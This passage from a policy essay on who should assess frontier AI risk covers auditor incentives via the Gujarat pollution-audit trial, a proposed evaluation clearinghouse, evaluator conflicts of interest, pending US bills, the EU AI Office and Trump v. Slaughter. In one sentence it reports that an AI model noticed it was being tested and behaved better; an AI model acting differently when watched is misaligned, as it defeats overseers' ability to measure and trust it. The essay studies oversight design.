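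The dispute matters because assessors need help from insiders. At OpenAI, the investigators relied on staff to explain how the company had assembled its data, and they thanked the researchers for being forthcoming. Insiders can also tell an assessor which file to ask for. An OpenAI employee now has to wonder whether a helpful answer might later count as mishandling information, so the safest course is to check with a lawyer and answer only the question asked. Employees could become this cautious even if OpenAI treated the three fairly, because they don't know exactly what counted as mishandling. The assessor would have trouble noticing the change, since it can't tell when someone has decided not to mention something.

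A company could reduce the problem by signing a written agreement that lists which employees may speak to the assessor and on what subjects, and by promising in it not to punish them for honest answers. The company could still act against anyone who leaked to a competitor. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover what they tell a private assessor.

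### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Highly polluting factories there had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm, which measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The other factories kept the old system. The new one had four parts:

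1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from factory chimneys, when about 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

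The factories under the new rules also cut their emissions, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. This drop was modest, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the engineers' return visits. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random throughout the state.

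### How far the trial applies to AI

AI companies choose their own assessors, much as Gujarat's factories once chose their own auditors. An assessor who writes a harsh report may not be hired or invited back. Apollo is closer to the old Gujarat auditors because its clients also pay it. METR refuses fees, but this matches only one part of the Gujarat reform, and METR still has to consider whether a company will give it access again.

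The Gujarat trial shows that the way a profession's members are chosen and paid can corrupt much of their work, and that better arrangements can quickly improve it. It doesn't show how often AI assessors slant their findings. False reports were routine in Gujarat, but nothing suggests that METR or Apollo has falsified a result.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instrument and get roughly the same number. Assessors could repeat a test of whether a model can complete a hacking task, but they have no agreed instrument for deciding whether a company could lose control of its agents, so two honest teams could read the same transcripts and disagree. A factory manager might burn cleaner fuel on the day of an audit, but an AI model can itself notice that it is being tested and behave better, as AISI found with GPT-6.2 Astra.

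The Gujarat regulator could also shut down a factory, so managers had a reason to care what an honest report contained. An American AI company can publish an unfavourable assessment and carry on unless customers or politicians object. Honest assessors would still tell the public more, but the trial gives no reason to expect companies to become safer if nobody can act on the reports.

Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because many auditors could do much the same work. Very few organisations can assess frontier AI, and they specialise. If Apollo's experts on deception were randomly assigned to assess biological weapons risk, their assessment would be independent but probably not very good.

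### A clearinghouse for auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that AI companies should no longer choose their own auditors. They complain that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors the companies have selected. This is slightly overstated, since METR tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, but it is nearly true of unreleased American models.

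Their federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system, and some of the money would help new auditing firms start. For example, a company that wanted an audit of its next model would pay the clearinghouse, which might choose one of six accredited firms. That firm would report what it found, knowing that the company could not pick a more lenient auditor the following year.

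| Part of the Gujarat reform | The clearinghouse |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | A neutral intermediary assigns auditors, though not necessarily at random |
| Payment from a central pool | Yes, from industry fees |
| Independent re-checks | Not one of the four main recommendations, though government oversight could include them |
| Compulsory audits | No, companies opt in |
| A regulator that can act on the result | Not part of the clearinghouse's main functions |

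The clearinghouse would therefore fix the two most obvious problems in Gujarat, which were that the factory chose its auditor and controlled the fee. Re-checks deserve more emphasis. The clearinghouse could ask a second firm to repeat a random tenth of all capability tests, without ever telling the first firm which ones. For judgements that nobody can repeat exactly, it could give a second team the same evidence and publish any disagreement.

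Voluntary participation is a bigger weakness, because a company that expects a bad report can stay out. Customers, insurers or government buyers might insist on audits, which would help. Otherwise Congress would have to make audits compulsory, perhaps through one of the bills that would license auditors.

An assigned auditor would still need the company to grant access. OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation would have been just as restrictive if a clearinghouse had chosen METR. The clearinghouse could require standard terms that let a company remove trade secrets and dangerous details but not rule out questions about its safeguards. Based on the evidence from 2026, I think such terms would matter at least as much as neutral assignment.

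Garcia and Siegel Singh expect more partisan influence over federal agencies after recent Supreme Court decisions, which is partly why they want private firms to do the audits under government supervision. But a president who could pressure an agency could also pressure the clearinghouse. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days, apparently because of a former employer, and an administration could likewise withhold accreditation from firms it disliked. Randomly assigning audits under a published procedure would make favouritism in particular audits easier to spot, but it would not help a firm that had lost its accreditation.

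### A small labour market

Only a small group of people know how to assess a frontier model, and evaluators compete with AI companies to hire them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. Balesni worked at Apollo and Korbak at AISI before they joined OpenAI. Greenblatt has moved from Redwood to METR since the Hugging Face report. Barnes wrote that METR has to pay for people who might otherwise join AI companies, because it cannot judge the companies' increasingly complicated safety arguments without them. Much of the $71 million will presumably go on salaries.

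These moves give assessors knowledge they could hardly get otherwise. Someone who has trained a large model knows which records a company keeps and which of its explanations sound wrong. But a METR researcher may be assessing former colleagues and may want to work with them again. Reporting a technical flaw is unlikely to hurt that researcher's job prospects, as with AISI's testers. Writing that managers ignored the flaw is riskier, and assessors can soften that criticism without changing any numbers.

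METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw. He also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

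Gyges is right about the lack of authority. METR lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, so the six at Anthropic are also a large share of its capacity. But his standard for personal ties would be hard to meet, because so many people in this field have worked together or live in the same few neighbourhoods. Apollo's rule on financial interests is easier to apply, but in a small organisation it could exclude the one person who understands a company's systems. Assessors could also bar staff from assessing their most recent employer for a year, and publish who worked on each report and where they had worked before. That would keep most of the experts available and let readers judge the connections themselves.

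### The assessors on the four tests

METR has had remarkable access for a private body. It has tested internal models at four companies, read raw records of agents' reasoning and placed staff inside Anthropic. Scott Wallsten's endowed institute, which would need no access to models, could not have done this work. But companies can narrow or end METR's access, and so far they have tended to restrict outsiders most on questions about their own conduct.

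METR reports its findings candidly, describing weaknesses in companies' monitoring and naming the companies. It is also unusually open about what it could not check. However, redactions prevent readers from testing some of its most important judgements. Apollo's published norms give readers less information than METR does about what a client may remove.

The companies are the main users of this work. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face investigation for its own report, and OpenAI and Anthropic learned of weaknesses in the systems that monitor their agents. Governments have begun to use it too. AISI's directors cited a METR figure in their letter to Burnham. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September, when senators were already questioning OpenAI about the break-in, as *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports. No government is known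 to have stopped or delayed a model because of an external assessor's findings.

METR should be able to keep operating if it falls out with any one company, because its money comes from elsewhere. But it would then have to assess that company's models after release, as it did with DeepSeek's, and would learn much less about the systems the company was using internally. Apollo has more to lose from a report that a client dislikes, because a falling-out would mean losing a paying client as well as access.

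## Proposals for where AI risk assessment should sit

Five measures in the US Congress would change how the government assesses frontier AI. All five would keep the work in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who should test the models and whether the government should be able to stop a release. None had become law as of 4 December 2026.

| Measure | Who would test models | Power over a release | Progress |
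|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private auditors, and Commerce's testing centre | Companies could ignore their auditor's advice | A draft from June 2026, since split into separate bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The testing centre | None | Cleared the House Science Committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | The government could block a dangerous model | Introduced in July, later revised |
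| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | A company would need approval first | A new Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model | Discussion draft |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Any bill still pending on 3 January 2027 lapses with this Congress, so most sponsors will probably have to start again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Democrats will control the next Congress. That should help the stricter bills, though President Trump could veto them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also released principles that include federal testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call,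 2026).

### Elsewhere in the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act, which would move the testing centre, then called CAISI, out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, and could presumably dismiss them too. The draft authorises $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, about ten times what Congress now provides. The centre could also pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

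The centre would license private firms to audit the largest AI companies, a role that the Institute for Law & AI calls "quasi-regulatory". Each company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The centre would also monitor AI progress, according to FedScoop. This monitoring is the closest the draft comes to long-horizon assessment.

The strongest objection is that the White House, not NIST, caused the centre's troubles in 2026, when it removed Collin Burns and stopped the centre from publishing its reviews. A director one step closer to the secretary would have less protection from that kind of pressure and would lose NIST's reputation for neutrality. Supporters can reply that the centre's staff had little say in June partly because their warnings had to pass through NIST first, and that a bigger budget would make the centre harder to overlook.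 The budget also matters for staffing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which comments on a similar scheme, argues that testing requirements would bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff to keep up with new models. It adds that with about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

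The draft stalled over a different question, whether federal rules should replace state laws such as California's. Transformer reported in July that most Democrats thought the draft overrode too much state law.

The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law with up to $20 million a year, the most that House rules allowed the committee to authorise. It would also order a study of whether the centre needs more powers and whether it should move to another part of Commerce or become a separate agency within the department. A law would make the centre harder to abolish quietly, but Pete Hegseth closed the Pentagon's net assessment office in a day even though Congress had required the Pentagon to maintain one.

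The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre alongside the testing centre. Commerce would fund and direct it, but a contractor would hire the staff and could attract better scientists than the civil service can. However, the laboratory would also help Commerce promote exports of American AI, so its scientists might have to warn foreign buyers about products that Commerce was promoting.

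### Energy, War or State

Commerce exists to promote growth, and some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the centre to a department with a different mission. The talks were preliminary when Transformer reported them in July, and no bill would require the move. Whichever department housed the centre, that department's secretary would probably appoint the director and control the budget.

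The Energy Department has the best technical case. It has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their scientists can judge whether a model's answer about a bomb would work, a subject few people elsewhere may lawfully discuss. The objection is that the department is also the AI companies' partner, which creates a conflict of interest. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those jobs between two agencies in 1974. Defenders could answer that a separate laboratory that took no part in the supercomputing work would reduce the conflict.

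The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, knows most about military uses of AI and already includes the National Security Agency. But it is also a large customer for AI models and has been in a public dispute with Anthropic, so both rivals and allies would doubt its verdict on that company. It does have some experience of criticising its own purchases. In 1983 Congress created an office to test weapons under realistic conditions, and a major programme generally cannot enter full production until that office has reported to the secretary and Congress. This gives officials a reason to want the report, much as Congress's budget rules create demand for the Congressional Budget Office's work. The requirement did not stop Hegseth from cutting the testing office's staff by about half in 2025.

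The State Department would suit an assessor whose main task was to support an international agreement, since negotiators need to know what other countries can do and whether anyone could detect cheating. State's intelligence bureau also has a good record of candour. In 2002 it disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. However, State has few people who can test a frontier model and no regular dealings with American AI developers. It could obtain test results from another department, but that department would then be the main assessor.

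### Bills that would let the government block a model

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government stop dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act. The July version would have required the largest developers to hire independent auditors, report serious incidents, and assess catastrophic risks, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. It would also have set uniform national standards. Obernolte sponsored that version but is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised version, which has no binding federal safety standards.

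Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the bill, argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are responsible for real-world outcomes, according to a statement posted by Capitol Releases. But verifiers may compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did when factories chose them. Freedman would reply that careless verifiers are held accountable for their mistakes. That could work for frequent failures, such as weak safeguards against fraud, but it would work poorly for a rare catastrophe, because a verifier could approve twenty models without an accident and nobody would know whether it had been careful or lucky.

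In September a group of organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that the government must set binding standards and make independent audits compulsory, demands that FRONTIER does not fully meet.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said a law should require them everywhere. Hashim and colleagues think his licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But approval at release comes late if the company has already spent months using the model to build the next one.

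The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company's own staff or customers could use it. The model would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block it. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office.

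The draft also gives the government a reason to make long-horizon assessments. The testing centre could require companies to set and stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. To judge a company's limit for 2029, officials would need to estimate which capabilities might be dangerous by then and how much safety work could be done first. Their assessment would inform a specific decision, unlike Global Trends and most British horizon scanning.

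Embedded evaluators could come to share the company's views, because they would work every day beside engineers who earned far more and might later hire them. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a Columbia professor, found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and normally moves them after seven years at most. AI evaluators could rotate much sooner, though each departing evaluator would take some knowledge of the company's systems with them. The bill's defenders can fairly reply that METR's staff already face the same temptation inside Anthropic and have no legal authority.

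The other large problem is delay. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every five months, which is slightly slower than AISI's latest estimate, it would grow about twelvefold in those 18 months.

### The European AI Office

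The European Union already combines AI risk assessment and enforcement in one institution. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which appoints the office's head, funds it and directs its work. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model or hire experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

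A panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission chooses the experts and does not have to act on an alert, but the panel gives it a second opinion from people who don't work for it.

The office gets some of its long-range analysis from the companies. Most of the leading American developers have signed a code of practice under which they estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. These estimates should be well informed, since the companies know their own plans, but a company that expects problems has a reason to give a later date. The office would need its own forecasters to challenge the estimates.

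Critics of combined bodies worry most that companies will tell an enforcer less than they would tell a scientist. That objection applies to the AI Office, and its defenders reply that a company that withholds a document from the Commission risks a fine. Regulators may also become reluctant to publish findings that embarrass them, such as evidence that a model they licensed is unsafe. This is a bigger problem for the MONITOR Act than for the EU, because the AI Act does not require approval before release and the Commission therefore has no earlier approval to defend.

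The Commission negotiates trade with the United States and wants more AI investment in Europe, so commissioners might hesitate to withdraw an American model even if the office's testers advised it. A body that both tests models and enforces the rules can work if its testers publish their findings before the political decision, with only the dangerous details removed. Outsiders could then see when the enforcer had overruled the testers.

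### An independent agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some agencies by allowing the president to dismiss their leaders only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He gave no such cause and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026.

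Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). His argument has four steps:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to one president.
2. Officials who use that power are the president's subordinates, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. Roberts finds support for this in the first Congress's debates of 1789 and a Supreme Court decision of 1926.
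3. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, which are all executive powers.
4. Congress therefore cannot restrict the president's right to dismiss the FTC's members.

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had upheld the same restriction, reasoning that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts. Roberts's opinion overrules that case but leaves one exception. An agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may still be independent, and Congress may create agencies to help with its own work. The opinion contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature".

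An AI assessor might fit the exception if it only tested models that companies offered and reported the results to Congress. It would probably fall outside the exception if it licensed models. Compulsory access is a harder question, because an agency that can fine a company for withholding a model is enforcing the law against a private party, which Roberts calls executive power. Congress may have to choose between an assessor whose head is hard to dismiss and one that can compel companies to cooperate.

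The assessor could sit in Congress, as the Office of Technology Assessment did. That office's board could issue subpoenas, and the president could not dismiss its director. But a company could fight a subpoena in court for months, and Congress could stop funding the assessor, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists weaker protections that Congress could still adopt. It could require Senate approval of an agency's leaders, a minimum number of members before the agency can act, or a supermajority for important votes. These would slow the agency down, and a president could exploit some of them. When Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members left to decide cases.

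The Court also did not decide whether Congress may still protect officials appointed by a department head, such as the testing centre's director under the Great American AI Act. Ordinary staff may be less secure too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and mentioned no exception for civil servants, although other precedents protect them. The Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor on the same day, but the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow. A new AI agency also could not claim the Federal Reserve's historical roots in the early national banks.

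Roberts's main objection to independent agencies is that voters cannot tell whom to blame for the agencies' decisions. This objection is serious for a body that can ban a product, but less persuasive for one that only assesses risk, because a president who disagrees with its report can ignore it and answer to voters for the consequences.

Congress can also require officials to respond to an assessor's recommendations, even where it cannot protect the assessor's head from dismissal. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines or railways. It began within the Transportation Department in 1967, and Congress separated it in 1974 because it often had to criticise that department. The transportation secretary must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days. *Slaughter* casts doubt on the board members' protection from dismissal but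 does not affect the duty to reply. The descriptions of the five AI measures mention no similar duty for the government, and adding one would cost very little.

### Panels that answer to many governments

An international panel would be harder for any one president or prime minister to control. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of Britain's 2023 AI summit, comes closest to a working example. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and AISI provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominated people to advise on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say.

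The report looks further ahead than most government testing. It considers how AI might develop by 2030, including whether progress might stall or AI might greatly speed up its own development. It makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to respond. The United States declined to back the second edition, but it was still published. The report depends heavily on Britain, and a prime minister who closed AISI would also close the report's secretariat.

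The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February from a list proposed by the secretary-general. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel reports every year to a UN meeting on AI governance and may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The United States voted against the appointments. US opposition is a serious weakness because most companies that build frontier models are American and the panel has no right to see their data.

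Both panels avoid the most laborious part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's procedure, in which governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists who write the reports attend and can resist changes that contradict the evidence. Once a government has approved a finding, its negotiators cannot easily dispute it.

Governments can also use the approval process to remove inconvenient material. In Berlin in 2014, they cut charts grouping countries' emissions by income from a summary, partly because some feared how others would use the charts in climate negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. The climate panel's main assessments also take five to seven years, while Bengio's team published two updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too slow.

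The strongest objection to the AI panels' lighter procedure is that governments can praise a report without accepting anything in it. The panels' defenders reply that governments would use line-by-line approval to weaken the warnings, and they are probably right. The United States and China, for example, would have to agree on every sentence about which country's models were more dangerous. Governments could instead promise to publish a written reply to each report, much as the American transportation secretary must. This would leave the scientists' text unchanged and require officials in each country to read it.
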